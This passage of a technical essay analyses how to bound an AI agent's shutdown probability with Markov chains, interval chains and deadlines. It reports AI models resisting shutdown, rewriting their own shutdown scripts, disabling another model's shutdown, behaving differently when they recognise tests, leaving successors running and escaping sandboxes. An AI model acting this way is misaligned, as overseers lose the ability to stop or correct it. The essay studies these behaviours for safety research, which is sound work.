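(nᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + aᵢ).

Smoothing has a large effect in small samples. If 30 runs of the four-state agent all end in shutdown, and the expert allows a transition to Trap from both W and R, the smoothed chain still has a failure probability of about 0.06. Smoothing adds one imaginary failure for each working state, and together these have about the same effect as two real failures in 30 runs.

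Without smoothing, the learned chain has a convenient property. Suppose that m runs all start in the same state and end in Off or Trap. Every visit to a working state either starts a run or follows a step from a working state. The visit counts nᵢ therefore satisfy the same equations as m times the expected visits in the learned chain, so the chain's expected number of visits to i is nᵢ/m. Multiplying by the share of those visits that led straight to Off, and adding up, gives

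h = Σᵢ (nᵢ/m) × (nᵢ,Off/nᵢ) = (number of runs that shut down)/m.

This equals the frequency one gets by counting runs, even if the agent does not behave like a Markov chain. So building a chain adds nothing if the only question is how often this agent shuts down from this starting state. A chain is useful for other questions, such as how risky the agent's current state is or what happens after one row changes.

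### How many runs a learned chain needs

ProbGuard's sample-size analysis requires enough data to estimate a whole class of probabilities, from every state, to within ε of their true values, rather than just a single frequency. The amount of data needed depends on a conditioning number B. For shutdown, let q be the lowest probability, over all working states, of leaving the working states within ℓ steps, where ℓ is the smallest number that makes q positive. B is at least ℓ/q. Since the chain has a probability of at least q of leaving in every block of ℓ steps, its expected run length is at most ℓ/q, so B is never smaller than the multiplier τ in the additive bound. In the four-state example, ℓ = 2 and q = 0.0098, so B is 204, about twice τ.

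The number of visits required to each state grows in proportion to B², because halving a statistical error takes four times as much data. In the four-state example, the formula requires over three million visits to R to estimate h within 0.1 at 95% confidence, and hence about three million runs. Estimating h directly from the outcomes of whole runs takes at most 185 runs for the same accuracy.

For ProbGuard's household tasks, B ranges from 1 to 481, and the analysis requires between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. In its driving tests, the car stays in the same state at more than 99.9% of steps, and B reaches 10⁷ to 10⁸. That makes the general guarantee impractical, so for driving the system uses unsmoothed counts and guarantees only the one property it monitors, which takes 185 to 1,016 runs. In the experiments, ProbGuard's developers deliberately recorded only 30 runs per task or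 scenario, to find out whether the warnings would be useful without certification. By counting alone, 30 runs without a failure can rule out only failure probabilities above about 10%.

The formula in the paper's main text also gives too small a sample size for states with three or more possible next states, because it uses the transition whose frequency is furthest from one half, which requires the fewest samples. The appendix correctly uses the transition that requires the most.

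### Does the monitor work?

In the Apollo driving simulator, ProbGuard raised an alarm whenever the estimated probability of staying safe fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe runs, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios. A threshold of 0.7 increased the longest of these averages to 38.66 seconds, but every safe run also triggered an alarm.

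The household agent, which used the language model GPT-4o-mini, behaved unsafely in 40.63% of tasks without a monitor and completed 59.38%. When the monitor halted the agent whenever the estimated probability of safety was below 0.9, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of tasks. When the monitor added a warning to the agent's prompt instead of halting it, the agent behaved unsafely in 14.07% of tasks and completed 47.74%.

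Both interventions change the chain, so the chain learned beforehand no longer describes the monitored agent. Halting adds a transition to Off from every state the monitor rates as risky, and a warning changes the agent's policy in those states.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. They found that runtime monitors guarantee safety only for single steps or short horizons. In one study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A developer who blocks one transition to a trap therefore cannot assume that the transition's probability moves to safe states. The evidence is weak, however, as the review gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest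 certainty rating.

### What merging states can hide

Predicates group many different situations into one state. Suppose state R in the example covers two kinds of request. The agent never falls into the trap on clear requests, but does so with probability 0.1 on ambiguous ones. If 1% of requests in testing are ambiguous, the merged row has a trap probability of 0.001, as before. If half are ambiguous after deployment, the merged trap probability becomes 0.05 and the failure probability rises from 0.001 to 0.051. Only the mix of situations inside R has changed; the agent's policy and the environment's response to each action are the same.

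Merging states can also hide how an agent's behavior depends on its history. Suppose that an agent that ignores one request ignores every later one. As before, it ignores the first request with probability 0.02 and falls into the trap with probability 0.001, so its true failure probability is 0.021. But observers have to cut off the runs that never end, and the merged chain treats each request as independent of earlier ones. It counts every refusal in those runs as a step from R back to W, so the computed failure probability stays at 0.001 however many refusals are recorded. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks for dependence on the previous state, but that check would miss this problem because about a hundred steps of ordinary work separate one request from the next.

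More data does not remove such errors. ProbGuard's developers acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover a poor choice of predicates.

Text generation requires merging very many states, because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, treat each possible string as a state and build a tree of continuations from a given prompt. At each step they keep the most likely tokens until these reach a set share of the probability or a maximum number, and pool the rest in a terminal state. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for such chains, then calculates how likely the text is to acquire a given property.

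Some models concentrate their probability on few tokens. Five tokens after the words "The player won because" produced 94 states for Gemma-7B and 255,085 for Mistral-7B. The Mistral calculation took about 13 hours and gave a probability of 0.0365 that the model's text would lean toward male terms.

That figure is exact for the pruned tree, but not for the model. The tree kept 80% of the probability at each step, or less where the cap of 15 tokens applied. After five steps, the terminal states may hold up to 67% of the probability even if the cap never applied. The true value could therefore be anywhere between 0.0365 and about 0.7, though the actual error may be much smaller. In a two-token test on Gemma-2B, increasing the cap from 9 tokens to 32,000 raised the result only from 0.004 to 0.005.

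For a shutdown guarantee, the safe choice is to count every pooled state as a trap. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, pooling 1% of the remaining probability at each token would leave 0.004% in the tree. Keeping the total loss to 1% means pooling at most about 0.001% per token, which is also the limit the additive bound gives.

### Testing whole runs or single transitions

Suppose a developer sees no failures in m independent runs. If the true failure probability is f, this happens with probability (1 − f)ᵐ, which drops below 5% once f exceeds about 3/m. So without using the chain's states or transitions, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that f is at most about 3/m.

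Now suppose the developer certifies each row of the transition matrix separately. In m runs, the agent visits working state i about mNᵢ times, where Nᵢ is the expected number of visits per run. If none of these visits led to a trap, the same rule limits the probability of a leak there to 3/(mNᵢ). The additive bound multiplies each leak by the expected visits and adds up the results. With w working states, this gives

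f ≤ Σᵢ Nᵢ × 3/(mNᵢ) = 3w/m.

The visits cancel, but a factor of w remains. Each of the w limits also has its own 5% chance of being wrong. For all of them to hold at once with 95% confidence, one can divide the 5% equally among them, which replaces the 3 with ln(20w). The table shows the limits on f after 3,000 runs without a failure. Whole-run testing gives a limit of 0.001 from the same number of runs.

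| Working states | Rows certified separately | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.3 |

The factor w comes from adding up separate limits for each row. This allows every row to leak at its maximum at once, but then a leak would almost certainly have appeared in the 3,000 runs. If the leaks add up to F per run, the chance of seeing none in m runs is about e^(−mF), whichever rows they are in. A single limit on the total is therefore 3/m again.

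Certifying transitions saves test steps when a change affects only a few rows. Suppose fine-tuning alters only how the agent responds to shutdown requests. The developer can keep the old evidence about W and test R by placing the agent there directly. Repeating 3,000 whole runs would take about 309,000 steps, while 3,000 tests of R take 3,000 steps and give almost the same limit on new leaks at R. If requests arrived once in a million steps, whole runs would take about three billion steps, and the tests of R would still take 3,000.

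The saving depends on the assumptions that row W is unchanged and that an agent placed in R behaves like one that got there by itself.

### Interval Markov chains

Measured probabilities usually vary with conditions. Su and Rosenblum point out that the message loss rate in the network-address protocol depends on network load, background noise, temperature and the time of measurement. They therefore prefer to give a central value with a margin of error.

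An interval Markov chain uses such margins directly by specifying a minimum and a maximum for each transition probability. It includes every chain whose rows stay within these ranges and sum to 1. The lowest shutdown probability among these chains can serve as a guarantee for all of them.

An iterative calculation gives the minimum probability h of reaching Off from each state. It starts with h = 1 in Off and 0 everywhere else. In each row, it gives every transition its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the destinations with the lowest h first, up to their maximums. It recalculates h from these rows and repeats until the values settle. The result is the same whether the unknown probabilities stay constant or vary within their ranges from step to step, because the worst choice in a state is the same at every visit.

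Suppose that the records of 1,000 test runs of the four-state agent contain the following counts:

- 102,040 steps from W, of which 1,020 led to R and none to Trap
- 1,020 steps from R, of which 999 led to Off, 20 to W and 1 to Trap

Standard 95% limits for each count give these ranges. The probabilities of staying in W and of moving from R to Off are set so that the probabilities out of each state sum to 1.

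| Transition | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| W to R | 0.0094 | 0.0106 |
| W to Trap | 0 | 0.00003 |
| R to W | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| R to Trap | 0 | 0.0047 |

In the worst case, both leaks are at their maximum, the agent returns from R to W as often as possible, and requests are as rare as possible, which gives the leak at W more chances to occur. The shutdown probability is then 0.9919. The next table compares the resulting limit on f with the limits from other methods.

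| Method | Limit on f |
|---|---|
| Additive bound with separate row changes | 0.08 |
| Relative bound for known transitions, additive bound for the new one | 0.011 |
| Interval chain | 0.0081 |
| Counting whole runs (1 failure in 1,000) | 0.0047 |

The additive bound performs badly because it treats the uncertainty about how often requests arrive as a possible leak. No perturbation bound that covers the same set of chains can give a lower limit than the interval calculation, which finds the worst chain in the set. But the interval calculation still gives a higher limit than simple counting, because it allows all the errors to occur at once. It also needs a correction for multiple tests. Widening the ranges so that all four hold together with 95% confidence raises the limit to about 0.011, and the agent no longer meets the developer's requirement of 0.99.

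A linear program solves this calculation in polynomial time, as it does for the limits on row changes that Chen and colleagues studied. Recent versions of PRISM, the model checker that ProbGuard uses, accept interval chains, and so does Storm, which Gross and colleagues use.

The problem becomes much harder when one unknown quantity affects several rows. If the share of ambiguous requests affects 50 states, using intervals allows a different worst-case share in each state, which makes the bound too pessimistic. Winkler and colleagues proved that handling such shared parameters exactly is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution in real numbers. For most agents, though, the main difficulty is finding ranges that still hold after deployment.

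### How far shutdown behaviour moves

Small changes in wording can shift a language model's probabilities substantially. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in their prompt with near-synonyms, "athlete" and "champ" gave much higher probabilities of male-leaning text than "contestant" and "jock".

Tests of shutdown show far larger effects. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2025, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. They asked thirteen models to solve a list of mathematics problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the models received a warning that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

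OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. The next table shows how often each resisted after the researchers added an instruction. For the two stronger instructions, Thorstad gives figures only for Grok 4.

| Added instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

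In the four-state example, these are changes to row R. Switching between the last two instructions changes Grok 4's row by at least 0.65 in total variation distance. If only row R can change, the developer in the example can tolerate a change of 0.0088, about 75 times less.

A resistance rate alone does not determine the effect on h, which also depends on what happens after the model resists. If the model goes back to work and someone can ask again, a 67% chance of resisting each request raises the example's failure probability only from 0.001 to 0.003. If it disables the shutdown mechanism for good, the same rate raises the failure probability to about 0.67.

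Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about dangerous agents from the experiment. It was a single study of one harmless task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after instructions were added. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment and attributed its resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the prompt gave shutdown priority. According to Thorstad, the DeepMind team also eliminated resistance in three models by telling them how to shut down, and separately by telling them that a more capable system would replace them, which should have made an agent trying to preserve itself resist more.

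This is reassuring about the models' motives, but motives are irrelevant to a perturbation bound. The same results show that one added sentence can change a row by almost the maximum possible amount. A developer can reduce the problem by including the clarifying instruction in every prompt, in testing and in deployment, but must then show that nothing else in a prompt has a similar effect.

Later tests cover newer models and more realistic tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs, so it tests row R directly instead of waiting for a request to occur. It covers seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tests each model with six versions of the request at ten points in each of 150 coding and terminal tasks, or 9,000 evaluations per model.

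The 60 responses within a task share much of their history, so they are not independent. *ShutdownMod* therefore computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks. If a model's responses within a task always agreed, 9,000 compliant answers would give only as much information as 150 independent ones, and the 95% upper limit on the refusal rate would be 2% instead of 0.03%. The resampling keeps the six requests fixed, so the intervals don't account for variation in wording, which had a large effect in Palisade's experiment.

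Removing safeguards can matter as much as changing the prompt. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports an assessment that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, published on 25 November 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro altered its own shutdown script in 40% of the relevant tests when the testers had added no guardrails. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia says the company had no say over the findings. The tests were scripted, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in real use. But V4 Pro is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, so a guarantee that depends on guardrails covers only the deployments that keep them.

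The presence of other agents may matter too. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had interacted positively in the past. It did so even though the prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. A Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared under such prompts, and that business users' prompts hardly ever stress the goal's importance. A chain whose states omit which other agents are present and how they have behaved would merge situations in which the model acts very differently.

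### When an agent recognises a test

All these measurements are reliable only if the agent behaves in tests as it would in deployment. This becomes less safe to assume as language models grow more capable, because they get better at telling a test from real use.

If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, its belief about whether the run is a test has to be part of the state. Testing and deployment then visit different parts of the chain, and even a perfect measurement of the transition matrix rows for the states visited in testing gives little information about the other rows.

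Suppose an agent fails only in runs it takes for real use. It takes every deployed run for real use, but only one test in a hundred. Its failure rate in tests is then a hundredth of its rate in deployment. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 0.1% in tests, but 10% in deployment. In general, the deployed limit is the test limit divided by the share of tests that the agent takes for real use. If that share is zero, no number of tests gives a limit.

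Making tests harder to recognise can improve the limit more than running more of them. Raising the share of tests that the agent does not recognise from one in a hundred to one in two improves the limit as much as running 50 times as many tests. *ShutdownMod* takes a step in this direction with a third of its tasks, which resume recorded sessions in the coding agent Claude Code with its normal tools. The share of unrecognised tests is still hard to measure, because an agent may recognise a test without revealing it.

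## What reaching a shutdown state does and does not guarantee

Even if a developer has measured everything correctly and the deployed agent's shutdown probability h is 0.999, the guarantee still depends on the argument's fifth premise, that reaching the shutdown state is enough for safety. Most writers on the subject require more.

### What the shutdown problem asks for

The usual starting point is the definition of "corrigible" in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

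The shutdown problem is a small version of this. Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also pursue its ordinary task unless the button is pressed, and build only successors that obey the button too. They found no goal that meets all of these conditions, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since.

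In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) requires an agent to be both "shutdownable", meaning it shuts down when we want it to, and "useful", meaning it otherwise pursues goals competently. If the only shutdownable agents are useless, developers may choose to build useful agents that are not shutdownable.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, state three conditions and call their combination shutdown instructability:

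- Obedience: if a human requests shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, stopping would be better than continuing.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

The third condition excludes an agent that makes itself so indispensable that switching it off would do too much harm. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions does the human no harm on average.

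Thorstad limits the problem to particular circumstances, such as when the agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, and replaces the button with any kind of request. He also drops the ban on the agent causing its own shutdown, since an agent about to do great harm might rightly encourage people to stop it. But the ban is meant to address Soares and colleagues' worry that an agent that wants to be off might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press the button.

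The shutdown probability reflects only some of these requirements.

| Requirement | Does h reflect it? |
|---|---|
| The agent shuts down when asked | Only that it does so eventually |
| It does not prevent requests | Only if it prevents them for good |
| It does not cause its own shutdown | No, causing it can raise h |
| It leaves no successors running | Only if Off excludes such runs |
| People ask when they need to | No |
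| Shutting down does no harm | Only if Off excludes harmful shutdowns |
| The agent works competently until asked | No |

An agent that turns itself off at the first step has h = 1 and is useless.

The average failure probability over all runs can also be low when failures are common in the circumstances that matter most. In the four-state example, the failure probability is 0.00102. If dangerous circumstances arise in 0.2% of runs and all the failures occur there, the agent fails to shut down in about half of the dangerous runs. A developer who accepts Thorstad's version of the problem therefore needs a separate shutdown probability for those circumstances, but only one ordinary test run in 500 would involve them.

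### Three agents with a high shutdown probability

The first agent resists for a long time before complying. Suppose that after each request it complies with probability 0.0979, falls into the trap with probability 0.0001 and goes back to work with probability 0.902. Compliance and the trap are each a tenth as likely as in the original example, so their ratio is unchanged and h is still 0.99898. But the agent ignores about nine requests in ten, and after the first request it runs for another 931 steps on average, instead of 3. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of safety allows such behaviour, and that shutdown instructability does not.

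The second agent ignores every request, so h = 0. If it is changed to move to Off with probability 1/N at every step, whatever its state or action, h becomes 1. Gunter and colleagues point out that this change makes any decision process "safe" by their definition, because the expected time to shutdown is then at most N steps. With N equal to a million, no row changes by more than one in a million, yet h rises from 0 to 1, above the compliant agent's 0.99898. No perturbation bound rules out this upward jump. The agent still behaves as before for about a million steps, on average, until it shuts down.

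The third agent complies at once but leaves successors running. Thornley mentions agents that copy themselves to new servers. An agent can leave successors running without wanting to survive. Under a proposal called utility indifference, an agent that shuts down receives a reward equal on average to what it would have gained by continuing, so it has no reason to resist. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. They prove that it would not give up any performance on its task, however little, to make the machinery respond to the shutdown button.

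How much successors matter depends on whether they obey requests. Suppose that each copy starts one further copy with probability c before it stops, and that every copy shuts down with probability h, like the original. The probability q that the whole family eventually stops satisfies

q = h(1 − c + cq),

so the failure probability rises from f to f/(1 − hc). For c = 0.01 it is 0.00103, barely higher than before, and for c = 0.5 it is 0.0020. An agent that always leaves a copy behind (c = 1) has a family that never stops, although every member obeys. If the copies ignore requests, q is only h(1 − c). With c = 0.01 that is 0.989, which already misses the developer's requirement of 0.99.

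A modeller can deal with the third agent by redefining the shutdown state. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only if all its subagents are too. Gunter and colleagues suggest the same for their safe states, but warn that detecting remote subagents may be difficult in practice. Dealing with the other two agents requires a larger set of states.

### Starting the clock at the request

We can add two items to the state: a flag that is set at the first shutdown request and stays set, and a counter of the steps since then. If the agent is not off after k steps, the chain moves to an absorbing state, Late, which counts as a failure. The quantity of interest is then the probability of reaching Off within k steps of the request.

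A good reason to include the shutdown request in the state is that an agent's behaviour before a request is poor evidence of its behaviour after it. This holds on both sides of a dispute between Thornley and Thorstad. Thornley proves that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so. Thorstad objects that an agent may prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once someone asks, because the request is evidence that continuing is dangerous, or because the agent cares about what people want. In his analogy, a dog would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. An agent would need some concern for people's wishes to behave this way, and Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train agents to do what we want.

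The earlier bound for a deadline now applies from the request onwards, so the probability of shutdown by the deadline changes by at most kδ. If the request can arrive in many states, the bound holds for each of them, so a developer can certify the state from which shutdown by the deadline is least likely.

The next table gives results for the four-state example with a row change δ of 0.001. The last column replaces k with the expected number of visits to working states between the request and the deadline.

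| Deadline k | Nominal probability of shutdown in time | Limit kδ on the loss | Limit from expected visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.9790 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| 10 steps | 0.9805 | 0.01 | 0.0012 |
| 100 steps | 0.9914 | 0.1 | 0.0023 |
| None | 0.9990 | – | 0.0031 |

The agent that seemed to meet the 0.99 requirement comfortably reaches that level only 84 steps after the request, because about a hundred steps pass between a request it ignores and the next one. Suppose the developer settles for 0.97 within ten steps. The limit kδ then permits a row change of 0.00105, about twelve times what the additive bound allowed for eventual shutdown with a requirement of 0.99. Using the expected visits raises the permitted change to 0.0089.

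The deadline also shows that the first two agents are unlikely to shut down in time. The agent that ignores nine requests in ten shuts down within ten steps with probability 0.105, and the agent with a one-in-a-million chance of stopping at each step does so with probability 0.00001. Computing the limit kδ for such agents doesn't require knowing how they behave after the request.

A relative bound is also simpler with a deadline. Missing a deadline of k steps means following some path of k steps, and each path's probability is a product of k transition probabilities. If none of these, including self-loops, rises by more than a factor of 1 + ε, the probability of missing the deadline rises by at most a factor of (1 + ε)ᵏ, regardless of the number of states. With k = 10 and ε = 0.01, a probability of 0.0195 rises to at most 0.0215.

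The flag and counter enlarge the chain from m working states to as many as m(k + 1), which is 22 instead of 2 in the example with a ten-step deadline. Computing with the larger chain is easy, but estimating its rows may be harder. If the agent's behaviour depends on whether a request is pending but not on how long it has been pending, the flag doubles the number of rows to estimate. If the behaviour also depends on the delay, for instance because the agent hurries to finish its task, each value of the counter needs its own data.

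### What the clock leaves out

The developer's statistic, the probability of shutdown within ten steps of a request, covers only runs in which a request arrives. Suppose that during ordinary work the agent has a new probability of 0.001 per step, taken from W's self-loop, of silently disabling the request channel, which puts it in Trap. The statistic falls by only 0.000005, even though in one run in eleven the agent disables the channel before any request arrives.

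Starting the clock when someone first tries to send a request fixes this. The probability that the agent is off within ten steps of that attempt falls from 0.981 to 0.891. The multiplier on δ is then the average wait for the first attempt plus k, or 110 in the example, so it again includes most of the run length. The deadline limits how long the agent can resist a request, but the agent can still use the wait before the first attempt to prepare.

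The repaired clock also doesn't detect an agent that persuades people not to ask for shutdown. If its reassurances lead overseers to request shutdown a tenth as often, it runs ten times as long before the first request, while h and its response to each request stay the same. One could start the clock when shutdown becomes necessary, whether or not anyone asks. That requires judging when continuing is worse than stopping, the same judgement that Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition requires. They concede that vigilance and caution both depend on what the human values. They add that a developer with a complete account of those values could build an agent that pursued them, and would have much less need for instructions.

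A commenter in an online discussion of Thornley's theorems, *The shutdown problem*, goes further and argues that no probability can express people's ability to press the button. An agent could replace its overseers with a random-number generator that presses the button exactly as often as they did. In the four-state example, row W would still have a request probability of 0.01 per step, but the requests would be unrelated to danger. The person who replied agrees that agents should not keep the probability of shutdown constant in every situation. A modeller can represent the difference by adding a state variable for danger, but only for the dangers they have thought of.

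Obedience is easier to test than vigilance because it concerns what the agent would do if someone asked it to stop, even when it would normally have talked them out of asking. *ShutdownMod* tests this by inserting requests into recorded runs. It also shows that stopping is not always right, since Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 unauthorised shutdown requests that the researchers hid in task data.

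What counts as off can also be unclear. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent that has begun a construction project should release its machinery immediately, which might endanger people nearby, or first dismantle what it has built, which could keep parts of the agent active for days. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that runs an electricity network. A ten-step deadline might make shutdown harmful, while a deadline of several days gives the agent time to do damage after the request.

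### Bounding failure by errors in learning and planning

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from the agent's goal instead of its measured behaviour. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights decrease in that order, with gaps large enough that success at the task never makes it worthwhile to act without approval, lie or cause irreversible effects. In a single round, an agent that exactly maximises this sum never does any of these things.

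Real agents learn their utilities imperfectly and plan imperfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned utility over all possible histories, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best policy's expected utility. Three safety margins, Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, follow from the weights. Nayebi counts it as a failure if the agent acts without approval, switches itself off unasked, lies or has an irreversible effect, and proves that the probability of failure in one round is at most

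(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

If all three margins are 10 and both errors are 0.002, the limit is 0.003.

The proof compares the agent with an improved version of itself. If the agent has probability p of acting without approval or switching itself off, making it wait instead raises its expected utility by at least pΔ₁. No policy can improve on the agent's by more than ε_ctrl, so p is at most ε_ctrl/Δ₁. The same reasoning covers lies and irreversible effects. The model error term is unnecessary because ε_ctrl already measures the shortfall in true utility. A developer who can measure the shortfall only in the learned utility needs ε_ctrl + 2ε_model, which is less than the published sum.

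This theorem requires the difference between the learned and the intended utility to be small in every history, including those that never occurred in training, but it doesn't require any transition probabilities to stay the same. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average and can be tiny even when the error in one rare situation is enormous. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of data coverage and generalisation. The same problem made the change between testing and deployment hard to bound.

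The theorem for several rounds is much weaker. With a discount factor γ and T rounds, the limit contains the factor

1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1).

Each margin must also exceed 2B_max·γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible contribution from the task. Raising one weight to widen its margin also raises B_max, so the conditions can all hold only if γ is below 1/11, although Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 in the best case. An agent with γ below 1/11 gives little weight to rewards beyond the next round, and for ten rounds the factor above exceeds two billion. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is larger. Clipping the task reward doesn't help, because the limit of 1/11 already assumes that the task contributes almost nothing.

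Two other parts of the theorem guarantee little. The first bounds the loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1. Over 100 rounds without a failure, the chance that this measure ever exceeds one half is at most 0.9988. The second guarantees the human a net benefit only if the task's worst-case utility is at least as large as its maximum utility, and in that case the permitted error is zero.

The framework does cover successors, since every agent the original creates inherits the same five utilities, but the guarantee ends if an attacker rewrites those utilities. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. The proof constructs an agent that runs an arbitrary program and misbehaves only if the program finishes, so a general test for misbehaviour would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A developer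 can still check whether a finite Markov chain can reach a trap by searching its listed transitions, but an arbitrarily modified agent need not resemble any chain the developer has analysed.

Whether an agent can misbehave within a limited number of steps is decidable. Nayebi states that a randomised algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether the probability of misbehaviour within the limit is exactly zero, even without revealing private details of the agent. That claim is probably too strong. Consider an agent that guesses values for the variables of a logical formula at random and misbehaves only if they make the formula true. It is safe exactly when the formula has no solution, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast algorithm can decide this for every formula. Sampling can, however, quickly distinguish a perfectly safe agent from one whose failure probability exceeds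 a chosen threshold. After m runs without a failure, the familiar upper limit on that probability is 3/m.

### An agent that wants to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of being helpful. The developers put the AI inside two nested sandboxes, with an off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as they can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability approaching a dangerous level lets the AI break out and switch itself off. For example, if unrestricted web access would be dangerous, the developers can set up a website that triggers shutdown when the AI visits it. An AI too weak to escape does best by being helpful.

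Here a high shutdown probability is a warning. If the AI switches itself off, the developers learn that its abilities are close to a dangerous level, and they should stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer derives an informal theorem, that nobody ever creates a dangerous AI, from four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try a more powerful one.
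- That AI does escape immediately and press the switch.
- The developers then stop.

The second assumption limits how fast capabilities may grow. Suppose a single number measures capability, and an AI needs 80 to escape and 100 to be dangerous. If each new AI exceeds the last by less than 20, the first one above 80 is still below 100. A jump from 79 to 101 would give no warning. Unlike the perturbation bounds, which concern one agent whose circumstances change a little, this argument concerns a series of agents, each only slightly more capable than the last. Slightly underestimating a jump can remove the protection completely, because the argument doesn't limit what an AI above 100 would do.

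Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and discusses several objections. An AI might spend all its time trying to escape instead of working. He replies that developers can make giving up clearly the better choice after a short while. The AI might also release other AI systems before it shuts down, to make sure that it stays off, or make major changes to the world while it waits for an opportunity. Asking for a quick and graceful shutdown addresses this only if the AI understands and adopts the request as intended. An AI that doesn't escape at first could still become a problem if people came to depend on it and it found a way out years later. Conitzer therefore recommends escape routes that an AI either finds straight away or never finds.

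His main defence is that developers can add the shutdown goal to other safety methods as a failsafe. Even if they overlook one dangerous ability, another may develop first and trigger the switch. The last assumption depends on how the developers respond to each shutdown. If they strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the AI back on every time, each new warning comes at a higher level of capability, until that level is no longer below the dangerous one.
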